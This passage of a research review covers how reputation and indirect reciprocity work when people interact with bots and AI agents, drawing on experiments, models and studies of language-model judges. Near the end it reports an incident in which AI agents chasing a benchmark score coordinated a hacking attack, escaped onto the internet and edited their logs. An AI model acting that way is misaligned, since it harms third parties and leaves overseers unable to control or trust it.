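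Approval also varied within groups. In both versions of the game, participants who chose to attack the other team thought better of other attackers. Those who contributed more to their own team did not think significantly better or worse of attackers. A group may therefore contain some members who reward aggression and others who tolerate it, even if the group gains nothing from it.

Material benefit is probably not the only thing that wins approval. Otsubo and Yamaguchi cite a study by Benard and Doan in which people thought better of someone who retaliated for an insult to the group than of someone who retaliated for a personal insult. They also warn that leaders can persuade people that an attack serves the group when it does not, for example by claiming that rejecting immigrants is in the national interest.

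Refusing to help an outsider saves the donor something but usually doesn't benefit the rest of the group. If observers judge refusals as they judge attacks, they should not admire a member for refusing unless they believe helping would have left the group worse off. None of the three experiments tested this. They also measured only opinions of attackers, not whether anyone later helped the attackers.

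### Counted, but often for less

Of the three ways to treat conduct toward outsiders, counting it comes closest to what people do, although they often give it less weight than conduct toward insiders. The preference for partners who had been generous to the other party is hard to explain if people ignore or excuse such conduct. The punishments in Papua New Guinea show how much less weight it can get when responding costs the observer money. In open conflict, harming outsiders can leave a person's reputation undamaged or even earn approval, but people seem to admire it only if it benefits their own group.

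People's judgments depend on the information they have as well as on their values. When a score covered only the treatment of insiders, Americans who were otherwise willing to reward fairness across party lines had no way to do so. Real communities may often be in this position, because people hear more about insiders than about outsiders. Their members would then ignore the treatment of outsiders because they lacked information about it, and better records could change that. The results with merged scores suggest that the records would have to identify whom a person had helped.

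The models also depend on how often insiders withhold help from a member who has refused a good outsider, compared with one who has refused a good insider. None of these experiments measured this. In one earlier example, members would help outsiders only if observers counted more than 37.5% of acts toward outsiders. Ratings on a scale of 0 to 100 cannot be converted into such a share. An experiment could measure it by letting participants pay to help donors who had last refused either an insider or an outsider.

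Such an experiment would also need to vary what outsiders can give. Simpson's participants had a material reason to value someone who treated the other party well, since many of their future partners might belong to that party and cooperation benefited both sides. The result may not hold for outsiders who can never return help. None of these studies tested how people judge the treatment of agents they know to be artificial.

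## How people treat artificial agents, and how that treatment is judged

People may refuse to help a machine more readily than they would refuse a person. But whether machines are an excluded class depends on how onlookers judge the refusal.

### Defecting against cooperative programs

The donation game becomes a prisoner's dilemma when both players act as donors at the same time. A player may defect because she expects her partner to defect, or to exploit a partner she expects to cooperate. Researchers can tell these motives apart by asking players to predict their partner's choice.

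*Exploiting the machine* (Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2025) reports a laboratory experiment for Universitat Jaume I in Spain. Participants played either with other people or with an artificial agent that acted like a human player and on behalf of one. In one-shot games, people were as likely to cooperate with the artificial agent as with a person. In games with a fixed number of rounds, they were less likely to cooperate with it, and more likely to defect when they expected it to cooperate. Because the agent was playing for a person, participants could not excuse defecting on the grounds that a machine has no use for money.

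*Algorithm exploitation* (2021) found in nine experiments that participants expected AI partners to be as cooperative as people, yet cooperated with them less. In *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation* (2024), players who defected against an AI had expected it to cooperate 40.6% of the time, compared with 29.5% when they defected against a person.

Studies disagree about when people cooperate less with machines than with other people, which researchers call the "machine penalty". *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) describes the penalty as clearest in one-shot games without communication, but Barreda-Tarrazona and colleagues found no penalty in such games. People may have cooperated more with their artificial agent because it represented a person. If so, it is unclear why people still cooperated less with it in the longer games.

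How people treat a machine also depends on how it behaves. *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* describes a 2024 experiment in which 1,152 participants played a game with AI agents that had selfish, cooperative or fair personas. Only the fair agents got as much cooperation as people get from each other, although they sometimes broke promises made before the game. The cooperative agents' lower success resembles that of unconditional helpers in the models, who give others no reason to help them.

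### Why a mixed group showed no penalty

Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, found no such difference when people played in groups. Each group had three people and one bot, which the experimenters described as either a human or an AI. In each of ten rounds, members received 100 tokens and chose how many to put into a shared account. The experimenters multiplied the total by 1.5 and divided it equally among the four members. Depending on the group, the bot contributed everything, nothing or the group's average from the previous round.

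Among the 236 participants analyzed, those who believed the bot was an AI contributed an estimated 0.4 fewer tokens per round than those who believed it was human. The data rule out an average difference of more than about 4 tokens in either direction. Excluding 44 participants who had doubts about who was in their group did not change the conclusion.

The group design explains much of the contrast with the results from pairs, where defecting in a prisoner's dilemma hurts only the partner. In this group, each token contributed returned 0.375 tokens to every member, so withholding tokens from the AI also meant withholding them from two people.

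Participants also saw only the group's total contribution, so they could not tell what the bot had done. Groups whose bot gave everything contributed about as much as groups whose bot gave nothing. If participants hardly reacted to what the bot did, it is not surprising that they did not react to its label. Mutzner and colleagues therefore limit their conclusion to groups that receive anonymous, combined feedback.

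The stakes were also low. At 1,500 tokens to the pound, a full round's endowment was worth less than 7 pence. Such small stakes give people little reason to look for a partner to exploit, though they do not by themselves remove a machine penalty.

Playing in a group does not by itself stop people from cooperating less with machines. In *Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners* (Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2025), nearly 2,000 people played a repeated game of the same type and cooperated less with partners they believed were machines. Letting players reward or punish each other increased cooperation, but only the combination of rewards and punishments removed the difference between machine and human partners. Mutzner and colleagues point out that participants in that study believed all their partners were machines, whereas the groups in their own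 study were mostly people. They call for experiments that vary the share of machines.

In experiments described in PsyPost's *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* (2026), participants could let an AI make decisions for them, and did so about 40% of the time. Partners who knew an AI was involved treated participants worse. Partners who were unsure whether they faced a person or a machine behaved as they would with a person.

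The penalty therefore depends on what people know and whom their defection would hurt. A review, *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026), similarly concludes that AI does not consistently erode or strengthen cooperation.

### Reputation in networks with bots

Harrell and Traeger (2025), in *Reputation-based reciprocity in human–bot and human–human networks*, ran two experiments that gave participants a reputation later partners could act on, which none of the experiments above did. They paid participants according to one randomly chosen round and doubled every token a participant gave away.

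In the first experiment, 2,192 people played in ring-shaped networks of two people and two bots. Before giving, each donor saw how many tokens, from 0 to 10, their recipient had just given to someone else. The member deciding how much to give that donor then saw the donor's choice. Bots gave as many tokens as their recipient had just given. Participants knew which members were bots in some networks and believed everyone was human in the others.

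Over 11 rounds, people gave about half a token less per round when they knew that bots were present. People whose recipient was a bot accounted for the difference, giving an estimated 0.73 tokens less. Participants said they cared about their reputation equally in both kinds of network, but they considered bots less deserving of help. Controlling for this belief reduces the estimated difference to 0.38 tokens, which is no longer statistically significant.

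Giving less to bots also reduced what people received. Donors gave a recipient 0.38 tokens more for each extra token the recipient had given to someone else. On this estimate, someone who gives a bot 0.73 tokens less would get about 0.28 tokens less from a human donor and 0.73 less from a bot, which gives each recipient what that recipient gave someone else. Low giving can spread through such a network much as bad reputations spread under image scoring.

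The second experiment separated the wish to earn a good reputation from the wish to reward others for having one. Each of 1,985 participants decided 16 times whether to give away a single token, with a new partner each time. In some decisions nobody would learn what they had done, while in others a third party would find out before deciding whether to give them a token.

Participants were much more likely to give to both people and bots when a third party would know. Observation narrowed the gap between the two but did not close it. In private, the odds of giving to a bot were about an eighth of the odds of giving to a person, compared with about a fifth when a third party would know.

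Whether the third party was a bot or a person made no detectable difference, so participants did not exclude bots as observers, even though they helped bots less as recipients. They seem to have cared whether an observer could reward them, not what kind of agent it was.

Harrell and Traeger did not tell participants what would happen to tokens given to bots, so some may have thought the tokens would go to waste. They argue that this cannot fully explain the results, because earlier research found less generosity toward bots even when a person received the bots' earnings. The bots were also very simple, each just a picture of a robot with a letter for a name. People might respond differently to an agent that can talk or show emotion.

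### Whether a robot can earn a reputation

In *Cooperation Through Indirect Reciprocity in Child-Robot Interactions*, Neto, Pires and colleagues (2025) tested whether children judge a robot by how it has treated someone else. They analysed the choices of 116 children aged 8 to 10 in a stag hunt played with LEGO bricks. Each child could keep three bricks or risk them by cooperating. A child who cooperated gained two more bricks if the robot also cooperated, but lost all three if it did not.

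Each child first watched the robot play with another child, whom the researchers had privately told to cooperate. Of the children who saw the robot cooperate, 81% then cooperated with it, compared with 36% of those who saw it defect. Neto and colleagues conclude that indirect reciprocity extends to children and robots, and use the two percentages to simulate robots that learn from children's choices.

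Another possible explanation is that a child used the robot's past conduct to predict what it would do next, not to decide whether it deserved a reward. A child who wanted only to collect bricks should have cooperated if she thought the robot was more than 60% likely to cooperate too. That motive would be absent in a donation game, where the recipient makes no choice.

The experiment had no human partner for comparison. In *Children's Reciprocity and Relationship Formation With a Robot Across Age*, a separate study of direct reciprocity, Leisten, Heyselaar and colleagues (2025) found that children reciprocated to a robot much as they did to another child. Neither study examined whether a child who defects against a robot loses standing with other children.

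A bot's record affected whether adults helped it, but less than a person's record did. In eight of the decisions in Harrell and Traeger's second experiment, participants learned whether another player had given a token to someone, and then chose whether to give that player one. They gave to 43% of bots that had helped and about 12% of bots that had refused, compared with 68% of people who had helped another person and 16% of people who had refused to.

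### What observers do to people who refuse bots

The same eight decisions show what happens to a person who refuses to help a bot. Observers had to give up a token to help a donor, so these decisions are close to the experiment that was missing for human outsiders.

In *Trust within human-machine collectives depends on the perceived consensus about cooperative norms*, Makovi, Sargsyan and colleagues (2023) studied the same question with a different game, also for real money. A donor chose whether to share her money equally with a recipient who had none. An observer who knew her choice then decided how much of his own money to entrust to her. The experimenters tripled this amount, and the donor decided how much to return to him.

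For Harrell and Traeger's experiment, the table shows the share of observers who gave the donor a token. For the experiment by Makovi and colleagues, it shows the average share of their money that observers entrusted to the donor. All the donors were people.

| What the donor did | Observers who gave a token | Share of money entrusted |
|---|---|---|
| Helped a person | 68% | 68% |
| Helped a bot | 63% | 63% |
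| Refused a person | 16% | 14% |
| Refused a bot | 22% | 27% |

Donors who refused to help a bot fared much worse than donors who helped one. The difference was 41 percentage points in the first experiment and 36 in the second, compared with 52 and 54 points when the recipient was human. Observers therefore did not ignore or excuse these refusals, but they gave conduct toward bots only about four fifths as much weight as conduct toward humans in the first experiment and two thirds in the second.

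Observers could have disagreed in ways this average doesn't show. The first experiment would have produced the same figures if 79% of observers judged the treatment of bots exactly as they judge the treatment of people, while the rest ignored it and helped the donor 44% of the time whether the donor had helped a bot or refused to. If the lenient observers instead excused refusals, donors who refused a bot would receive more help than those who refused a person, but donors who helped a bot would receive no less than those who helped a person. In both experiments, donors who helped a bot received slightly less, although the difference was statistically significant only in the first. The results therefore fit somewhat better with some observers ignoring how bots are treated than with them excusing refusals, but all observers might have given the treatment of bots a little less weight.

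A modest discount in the reputational reward for helping bots can determine whether helping them is worthwhile when the benefit of help is not much larger than its cost. In Harrell and Traeger's experiment, a token from an observer was worth two to the donor. With a human observer, helping a person raised the donor's expected return by 0.52 × 2 = 1.04 tokens, slightly more than the one token it cost. Helping a bot raised it by only 0.82 tokens. At these rates, reputation alone makes helping a person worthwhile if the benefit is more than about 1.9 times the cost, compared with about 2.4 times for a bot. With b at 3 and c at 1, helping either would be worthwhile.

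Third parties were also less willing to punish people who refused to share with bots. In another part of the study by Makovi and colleagues, a third party could give up a quarter of his resources to make a donor who had not shared lose half of hers. When the recipient was a person, 48% of third parties punished the donor, compared with 27% when it was a bot. A donor who refused could therefore expect to lose about 24% of her resources if the recipient was a person and 14% if it was a bot. Sharing meant giving up half, so punishment alone did not make sharing worthwhile in either case.

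Punishing someone for refusing to share with a bot did little for the punisher's reputation. Observers entrusted 21 percentage points more of their money to people who punished a refusal to share with a person than to people who let it pass. When the victim was a bot, the difference was only 5 points, so people have less to gain from enforcing good treatment of bots.

Donors behaved as if they expected this leniency. 86% of those paired with a person shared, compared with 59% of those paired with a bot. In their explanations, 47% mentioned moral or other principles when everyone was human, compared with 21% when the recipient was a bot.

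Makovi and colleagues suspected that observers were unsure whether others thought people should share with bots, so they told some observers that most participants in an earlier study had said people should. The difference in trust between donors who shared with a bot and those who did not rose from 37 to 46 points. A version of the test with earlier participants who returned about a year later found no clear effect for these donors. Both analyses left out people who did not believe the message, so the effect on a whole population would probably be smaller.

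### Judgments of people who mistreat robots

Few other studies of how onlookers judge the treatment of machines use real stakes. In most, participants rate an incident or explain their reaction to it. These studies can show why someone might think badly of a person who mistreats a machine, but not whether that person would receive less help as a result.

One reason is that the act seems to reveal something about the person. In *The experience of humans' and robots' mutual (im)politeness in enacted service scenarios* (2024), 20 of 24 participants disapproved of people who are rude to a rude robot, mainly because the rudeness may harm other people or the rude person's own character. One said that bystanders would conclude that "the person is not a nice person in general". Half of the participants still thought such rudeness could be understandable or even acceptable, for example because robots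 have no feelings.

How humanlike the robot looks affects this reasoning. In *Whether We Care, How We Reason*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) showed 201 people videos of someone physically mistreating a spider-like, two-footed or humanoid robot. Participants' willingness to give a robot moral consideration depended on how humanlike it was. In *Beyond the Uncanny Valley* (2025), which used similar robots, people discussed the abuse of the spider-like robot mostly in terms of property and whether the robot could feel. With more lifelike robots, they were more concerned with the abuser's character and the risk to other people.

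Observers can judge people by how they treat robots without believing that robots can suffer, as long as they believe that conduct toward robots predicts conduct toward people. *Verbal Disinhibition towards Robots is Associated with General Antisociality* (2018) provides some support for this belief by linking verbal abuse of robots to general antisocial tendencies. *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions* (Harrell and Traeger, 2025) reports two experiments with 4,171 participants in which cooperative and uncooperative dealings with bots affected how people then treated other people.

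In research led by Taeshik Gong of Hanyang University in South Korea, some people who witnessed the abuse of a service robot copied the abuser, while others felt empathy and treated the robot more kindly (Robotics and Automation News, 2025). Their response depended largely on how humanlike the robot was and on their own moral identity.

Other ratings suggest the same leniency as the experiments with money. Harrell and Traeger cite a study by Liu, Zhai and Li in which observers considered aggressive driving more acceptable toward an automated car than toward a car with a human driver. They also cite *When it is ok to give the Robot Less* (Ayalon, Hok and colleagues, 2023), in which children aged 4 to 9 considered an unequal division of resources less unfair when a robot got the smaller share.

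People can approve of courtesy toward AI systems without supporting strong protections for them. In *What Makes AI Applications Acceptable or Unacceptable?* (2025), participants rated 20 ways of treating AI systems and found thanking an AI assistant the most acceptable. They also approved of apologizing to an AI and respecting its preferences, but did not extend this approval to a right to exist.

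### The experiment still needed

The two experiments with money tested whether people lose standing by refusing to share with a simple bot. They did not test what happens to someone who exploits an artificial agent she expects to cooperate (the behaviour Barreda-Tarrazona and colleagues observed), deceives an AI agent, or abuses a robot. Observers might judge these acts more harshly than refusing to give away a token.

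Observers also saw only one act by each donor, which makes it hard to tell whether they ignored the act or excused it. In a better experiment, observers would see some donors help or refuse a person and then help, refuse or deceive an AI agent, and other donors who met only the person. They would then decide whether to spend their own money on helping each donor.

The experiment needs donors who first helped a person, to show whether observers count a later refusal to help the AI agent against them. It also needs donors who first refused to help a person, because only donors with a bad reputation can show whether observers excuse the refusal to help the AI agent or ignore it.

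The experiment should also vary whether the AI agent acts for a person, since observers may object to the person's loss rather than to the treatment of the machine. Another version could let observers choose long-term partners, as in the networks of Democrats and Republicans. If each observer made one decision, an 80% chance of detecting a difference as small as that between 22% and 16% would require about 670 observers in each condition.

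## Models of populations that mix people and artificial agents

In experiments, observers disapprove of a person who refuses to help a bot, though less than of one who refuses to help a human. Those experiments are too short to show how such judgments affect cooperation once people start copying whoever does best. Several models address this by placing artificial agents inside a reputation system. The models differ in whether observers judge the agents' actions and whether anyone relies on the agents' own judgments.

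### Ordinary and fixed reputations

Pires and Santos (2024), in *Artificial Agents Facilitate Human Cooperation Through Indirect Reciprocity*, model a population of 100 that plays the donation game and shares one record of reputations. Most members represent people. Each of them helps everyone, nobody or only those in good standing, and tends to copy members who earn more. The rest are artificial agents, which all follow one of these three strategies and never change it. In the main example, a donation gives the recipient b = 2 and takes c = 1 from the donor, and mistakes in acting, assigning reputations and recognizing them each occur 1% of the time.

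In one version of these models, observers judge the artificial agents like anyone else, so the agents are not excluded from any role. In the other, the agents have a fixed reputation, good or bad, which excludes them as donors because their conduct cannot change it.

With a benefit this low, people on their own mostly defect. Under simple standing and stern judging, the population switches abruptly to almost full cooperation once artificial discriminators make up about 5% of it. If b is only 1.1, the share needed is about 15%. Adding these agents raises cooperation less under image scoring, and hardly at all under shunning.

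A 5% share of artificial agents can make a difference, even though discriminators in this example earn more than defectors only when they make up about half of the population. This is partly because of how people copy each other. Under simple standing, a discriminator among defectors earns about 0.5 less per round than they do. With the copying rule that Pires and Santos use, and the strength of selection from their later model, a defector who compares payoffs with that discriminator still switches 38% of the time. A discriminating person who compares payoffs with a defector switches 62% of the time, so without artificial agents people drift back to defection. Artificial agents never switch but can be copied, so they keep producing new discriminators until discriminators earn more than defectors. A rough calculation along these lines gives a threshold of about six agents in 100, close to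 what the full model shows.

When Pires and Santos prevented people from copying the agents, the effect was weaker but followed the same pattern, so copying explains only part of it. The agents also reward people in good standing and refuse to help defectors, so fewer people have to discriminate before discriminating becomes advantageous.

The agents are more useful when everyone always considers them good, especially under shunning. Under that rule, a donor can earn a good reputation only by helping someone who already has one, and good reputations are scarce. Agents with a permanently good reputation give everyone a chance to earn one. If everyone discriminates and observers misjudge 1% of acts, half of the people have a good reputation in the long run without such agents. About 92% do when the agents make up a tenth of the population.

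Agents with a permanently bad reputation still raise cooperation under the other three rules when they are few, because they reward good conduct and people can copy them, but they lower it when they are more numerous. Pires and Santos point out that these agents refuse each other and lower reputations generally. Part of the fall also comes directly from discriminators refusing anyone with a bad reputation. If half of the population consists of such agents and everyone else discriminates, at least half of all acts are refusals.

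The other two strategies do much worse:

- **Agents that always defect** destroy cooperation even in small numbers, under every rule and even when help is worth much more than it costs. Copying probably contributes here too, because these agents keep setting an example of defection however little they earn.
- **Agents that always help** leave people's own cooperation largely unchanged. They give as much to defectors as to anyone else, so they add the same amount to every payoff and give nobody a reason to change.

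In *Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents*, Song, Cimpeanu and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion using a model without reputation records. They find that AI agents spread fair behaviour in the ultimatum game more effectively if they make fair offers only to people who would reject unfair ones.

The result for permanently good agents depends on their programming. They keep discriminating only because their designers fixed the strategy. If they could adapt, defection would spread among them, as calculated earlier for agents whose acts go unrecorded. Pires and Santos warn against reading the result as an argument for uncritical trust in AI.

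### One agent among people who disagree

In the 2024 model, everyone agrees about everyone's reputation. Pires and Santos (2025) drop this assumption in *Artificial Agents Mitigate the Punishment Dilemma of Indirect Reciprocity*. Private records let disagreements about reputations spread, so without an artificial agent, cooperation in this model is close to zero under simple standing, stern judging and shunning, even when b is several times c. Under image scoring, cooperation persists but stays below 65%.

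Pires and Santos add a single artificial agent, which could also stand for many copies that share one database. In each encounter, a person meets the agent with probability τ and otherwise meets another person. The population again has 100 people, and errors in acting and in assessment each occur 1% of the time. People cannot copy the agent, so it can influence them only through reputations and payoffs.

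Pires and Santos also assume that people judge each other by one of the four standard rules but judge the agent by image scoring, which is simpler. They cite research that people judge each other by their intentions but machines by their actions.

If the agent discriminates, cooperation rises under all four norms. Under image scoring and simple standing, fairly rare encounters with the agent are enough to raise it. Under stern judging and shunning, cooperation stays low until encounters become frequent enough, then jumps so that nearly everyone cooperates. An agent that always helps lowers cooperation under image scoring and simple standing, and one that always defects lowers it in most cases.

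The simpler rule helps people agree, even under stern judging, which otherwise passes disagreement about a recipient on to the donor. Observers who judge the agent only by its acts nearly always agree about it, and therefore about anyone who helps or refuses it. Suppose everyone sees every act and misjudges 1% of them. If a tenth of each person's encounters are with the agent, two observers disagree about roughly 16% of people in the long run, instead of half. This benefit disappeared when Pires and Santos had people apply stern judging to the agent too, because people then disagree about the agent as often as about each other.

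Agreement does not always favour cooperators. In a population of defectors, a discriminating agent refuses to help nearly everyone, so people who judge it only by its actions consider it bad. Under stern judging, a defector then earns a good reputation by refusing to help the agent. This probably explains why defectors' reputations among people at first improve, and those of unconditional helpers worsen, as encounters with the agent become more common. The trend reverses for the helpers once cooperation is established.

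The agent can identify defectors more easily than people can. It treats itself as a good recipient, so it assigns a bad reputation to anyone who refuses to help it. It can then withhold help from defectors even while people are still confused about each other.

Eventually people may leave the work of discriminating to the agent. With simple standing and b at three times c, the population changes from nearly all defectors to mostly unconditional helpers and some discriminators. If every person helped unconditionally, the agent would be the only one to punish a defector, who would lose τb and save c. Helping would therefore pay if

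τb > c.

If b = 3 and c = 1, more than a third of encounters would have to be with the agent. The population would depend heavily on the agent, because people themselves would no longer refuse to help defectors.

Cooperation is generally higher when people judge the agent leniently, because people who help an agent with a good reputation can earn one too. Under simple standing and stern judging, cooperation is higher when people judge the agent by the same rule they use for each other, while under shunning it is higher when they judge the agent only by its acts.

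### The missing case

Neither model gives people a separate rule for judging each other's conduct toward artificial agents.

| Model | How observers judge what the agents do | How observers judge people's acts toward the agents |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, ordinary reputation | by the ordinary rule | by the ordinary rule |
| 2024, fixed reputation | not at all | by the ordinary rule |
| 2025, private reputations | by the act alone, or by the ordinary rule | by the ordinary rule |

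The agents with a permanently bad reputation come closest to an excluded class of recipients. Under simple standing, people earn a good reputation whether or not they help these agents, while under stern judging, helping them earns a bad one. But discriminators in this model also refuse to help the agents because of their bad reputation. The model therefore doesn't cover the case where an agent behaves well, everyone knows it, and refusing to help it still doesn't harm a person's reputation.

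The calculation about disagreement gives one indication of what would happen if observers left the agent out. The agent brings people's opinions together because observers count how others treat it. If they ignored those acts, a person's reputation would depend only on encounters with other people, and under stern judging observers would again disagree about half of the population. If they excused those acts, disagreement would stay low, at about 15%, but much of the agreement would be worthless because every defector who had just refused to help the agent would have a good reputation.

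A discriminating agent could still defend itself by refusing to help people who had refused it. This protection is limited in the 2025 model because the agent also updates its opinion of people when they meet each other. The agent's good opinion of a person lasts only until that person's next act and is worth τb, so people would have reason to help the agent only if τb > c. An agent that kept a separate record of how people treated it would be in the same position as the retaliating outsiders described earlier, and people would do better by helping it whenever b > c.

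Experiments could show which rule people use. *The Impact of Artificial Agents in Human Cooperation Through Indirect Reciprocity* (Pires, 2025) describes user studies, still in development, that measure the reputations people assign in encounters between humans and artificial agents.

### Agents that learn whom to help

Smit and Santos vary the rule for judging acts toward outsiders. In their model of a majority and a minority, observers might use stern judging within a group and simple standing between groups, so that helping someone with a bad reputation is wrong only if the donor and recipient belong to the same group. If the majority represented people and the minority artificial agents, this would fill part of the gap. But the rule depends only on whether the two belong to the same group, so it could not excuse people for refusing agents without also excusing agents for refusing people.

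The model shows how a learning agent might come to help only its own group without being designed to prefer it. Each agent estimates the value of helping and of refusing in four situations, which differ by whether the recipient is an insider or an outsider and has a good or bad reputation. When the agent helps, it lowers its estimate for helping in that situation. When someone later helps it, it raises its estimate for whatever it last did as a donor.

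If observers excuse every refusal to help an outsider, the agent later gets the same help whether or not it helped the outsider. Helping therefore appears worse by exactly c, and the agent learns to refuse. It can still learn to cooperate with good insiders, because refusing them is followed by less help. The agent doesn't need an opinion about outsiders to learn this, only a reward that depends on its reputation.

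Smit and Santos find that judgment rules favouring encounters within a group can still support fairly high cooperation and fairness if the agents' own strategies are biased in the opposite direction.

### Gossip among language models

Language models can pass on opinions in words as well as act on them. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested eight models in a donation game where no two agents met twice, and told each agent to pursue its own long-term interest. Only the donor and the recipient saw the donor's choice, but in one condition the recipient then sent a public message about it in one of five tones. Cooperation can be stable in this game if agents care enough about later rounds and the game has no known end.

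The table shows how often agents helped, averaged over five runs.

| Model | Without gossip | With gossip |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 36% | 99% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat | 0% | 94% |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% |
| Kimi-K2 | 0% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% |

Models built for reasoning followed their incentives most closely. They refused to help without gossip, and mostly refused even with it if they knew when the game would end. Some chat models kept helping even when helping did not benefit them. Small open models may need more encouragement to cooperate. Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *SODE*, report that small open reasoning models tended to pursue short-term gains in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, but several reciprocated more after a reminder to maximize their total payoff.

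Zhu and colleagues also tested whether defectors could exploit the system. When one agent always defected and never sent messages, the others helped it less and less as reports accumulated. In a harder test, two agents always defected, praised each other and spread false criticism of everyone else. With most models, the honest agents still earned more than the two defectors, because they checked the gossip against their own experience. Cooperation dropped sharply when Zhu and colleagues replaced the messages with a 0 or 1 and did not explain which was good.

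All the agents in this experiment were language models, and none belonged to an excluded class. But only the recipient reported what a donor had done. If a mixed community used the same system and people disregarded messages from AI agents, nobody would learn how people had treated those agents. That treatment would then not affect people's reputations, even if the community's rules counted it. An AI agent's protection would depend on whether people believed its reports or somebody else was watching.

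### Artificial agents as judges

People increasingly ask language models for advice about others, which makes the models observers too. In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025) tested 21 models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, on 43,200 short descriptions of someone helping or refusing to help another person. Each description included the model's supposed earlier opinion of the recipient, and the model had to call the donor good or bad.

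Nearly all the language models approved of helping a good recipient and disapproved of refusing one. Most also approved of helping bad recipients, but their judgments of refusing them varied, which places these models between image scoring and simple standing. Only Llama 3.3 70B came close to stern judging.

Pires and colleagues calculated how much people would cooperate if everyone adopted a given rule. With a shared record and b at five times c, cooperation was about 96% under stern judging, 75% under simple standing, 51% under image scoring and 24% under shunning. Most of the models' rules would therefore produce cooperation between 50% and 75% of the time. With private records, the order changed. Llama 3.3 70B's rule produced almost no cooperation, while rules close to image scoring still sustained a moderate amount.

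Instructions can change a model's rule. When Pires and colleagues told some of the models that their verdicts could affect other people's choices and that the goal was to maximize cooperation, those models moved toward image scoring. That shift might help where people keep private records, but with a shared record it would lower cooperation if the model had previously used something closer to simple standing.

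Nearly all the models also judged donors a little differently depending on the gender and cultural background that the names suggested, though the context of the request mattered more. Since all the names were human, the study does not show whether a model would judge someone less harshly for refusing to help an AI agent than a human. The same descriptions could test this if some of the recipients were AI agents.

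An AI's verdict affects someone's reputation only if people accept it. Yamamoto and Suzuki (2025) studied this in *Exploring condition in which people accept AI over human judgements*. They used a refusal to help someone with a bad reputation, which people tend to rate as neither good nor bad. In one of the two experiments they describe in *When humans hesitate, do we trust AI?*, participants read about an employee who refused to help a selfish colleague, and then saw a manager's verdict. The participants accepted the verdict about equally whether the manager was a human or an AI.

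In the other experiment, participants saw an AI and a human disagree about the refusal. They preferred the AI only when it approved of the refusal and the human condemned it. When the judgments were reversed, they had no clear preference. Yamamoto and Suzuki suggest that a human who approves may seem to endorse retaliation, while an AI seems to be applying a rule, but they did not measure this.

These results show no sign that people exclude AI as an observer, which fits the earlier finding that donors cared equally about being seen by a bot or a person. They also suggest that AI could influence which rule a community uses. Simple standing and stern judging require people to approve of certain refusals to help, which many hesitate to do, and an AI's approval might make that easier. But participants only rated the verdicts, so the experiments do not show whether an AI's opinion would change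 whom people help.

### Whether language models favour their own kind

AI observers might also judge more leniently when the victim is human, or when the wrongdoer is another AI. Experiments have so far tested whom language models favour when dividing points, not how they assign reputations.

In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Chen (2026) divided agents into groups with arbitrary names such as Blue and Gold. After ten rounds of sharing points, each agent divided ten more points between an insider and an outsider. When agents could not keep any points, the group name alone often produced strong favouritism. When they could, the effect of the name fell to about 2 points in most models that had shown it. What agents had seen others do then mattered more. Across 15 OpenAI models, agents favoured insiders after watching groups favour their own members, treated both sides almost equally after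 watching equal sharing, and favoured outsiders after watching their own group do so.

A person's record could also outweigh their group label. When an insider had been stingy and an outsider generous, the 11 stronger models gave more to the outsider, while the four smallest still favoured the insider. GPT-6 Astra split points equally in almost every live game, but it favoured its own group after reading an invented history in which everyone else had favoured theirs. Claude Opus 5.5 hardly favoured insiders even after reading such a history.

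If AI agents carry this tendency into mixed communities, they may learn whether conduct toward AI counts toward reputation by watching people. An agent that repeatedly sees people turn AI agents away might start doing the same. Chen's experiments make this plausible, but they included no human groups.

In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026), AI agents favoured their own group over another group of AI agents, but stopped when told that the other group was entirely human. This is evidence against a simple preference for AI over people, at least when agents are sure whom they are dealing with, but it doesn't show how an AI observer would judge a third party. A direct test would show AI judges the same refusal to help, varying whether the donor and the recipient are human or AI, and then let the judges decide whether to help the donor.

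## The argument for counting defection against AI agents

Observers give some weight to how a person treats bots, but less than to how that person treats people. Communities and companies that keep reputation records have to decide whether to give it more. The case for counting defection against AI agents rests on four premises:

1. Cooperation between people and AI agents is worth having.
2. If defecting against AI agents doesn't damage anyone's reputation, selective exploiters do best.
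3. Their success harms people, and not only the agents.
4. Counting these defections would prevent the harm at an acceptable cost.

The argument fails for any kind of agent for which one of these premises is false, but it may still hold for others.

### Whether the cooperation is worth having

AI agents can make cooperation possible between people who would otherwise not trust each other. In *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, Ao and Wu (2026) model people who let AI agents play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma for them. Some people are selfish. The rest are conditional cooperators, who want to cooperate if their partner is likely to do the same, but nobody can tell who is who. Each person chooses either a "moral AI", which can only cooperate, or an unconstrained one. Both players see which kind the other has chosen before they act.

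With the payoffs of the donation game at b = 3 and c = 1, each player earns 2 from mutual cooperation. Suppose conditional cooperators value that outcome at 2 more than its payoff. Without AI, they cooperate only if they make up at least half of the population. If they make up 40%, everyone defects and earns nothing. When people can choose an AI, in the model a quarter of the population, all of them conditional cooperators, adopts the moral AI. Conditional cooperators then earn about 0.31 on average and selfish people earn 0.75, so both groups gain.

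Cooperation with an agent can also harm third parties. Ao and Wu cite experiments by Köbis and colleagues in which machine agents were much more willing than human delegates to carry out fully unethical instructions. Someone who helps a fraudster's agent may be helping with the fraud. *A warning about 'model welfare'* (Suleyman, 2026) describes an incident in which about 1,200 AI agents, told to maximize their score on a benchmark, coordinated a hacking attack, broke out onto the internet and edited their logs to hide it. Refusing to help agents like these should not damage anyone's reputation.

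The first premise can allow for this, because simple standing already lets donors refuse recipients with bad reputations. But that works only if observers know what agents have done. A community that wants people to treat agents well therefore also has to record how agents behave.

### Whether exploiters do best

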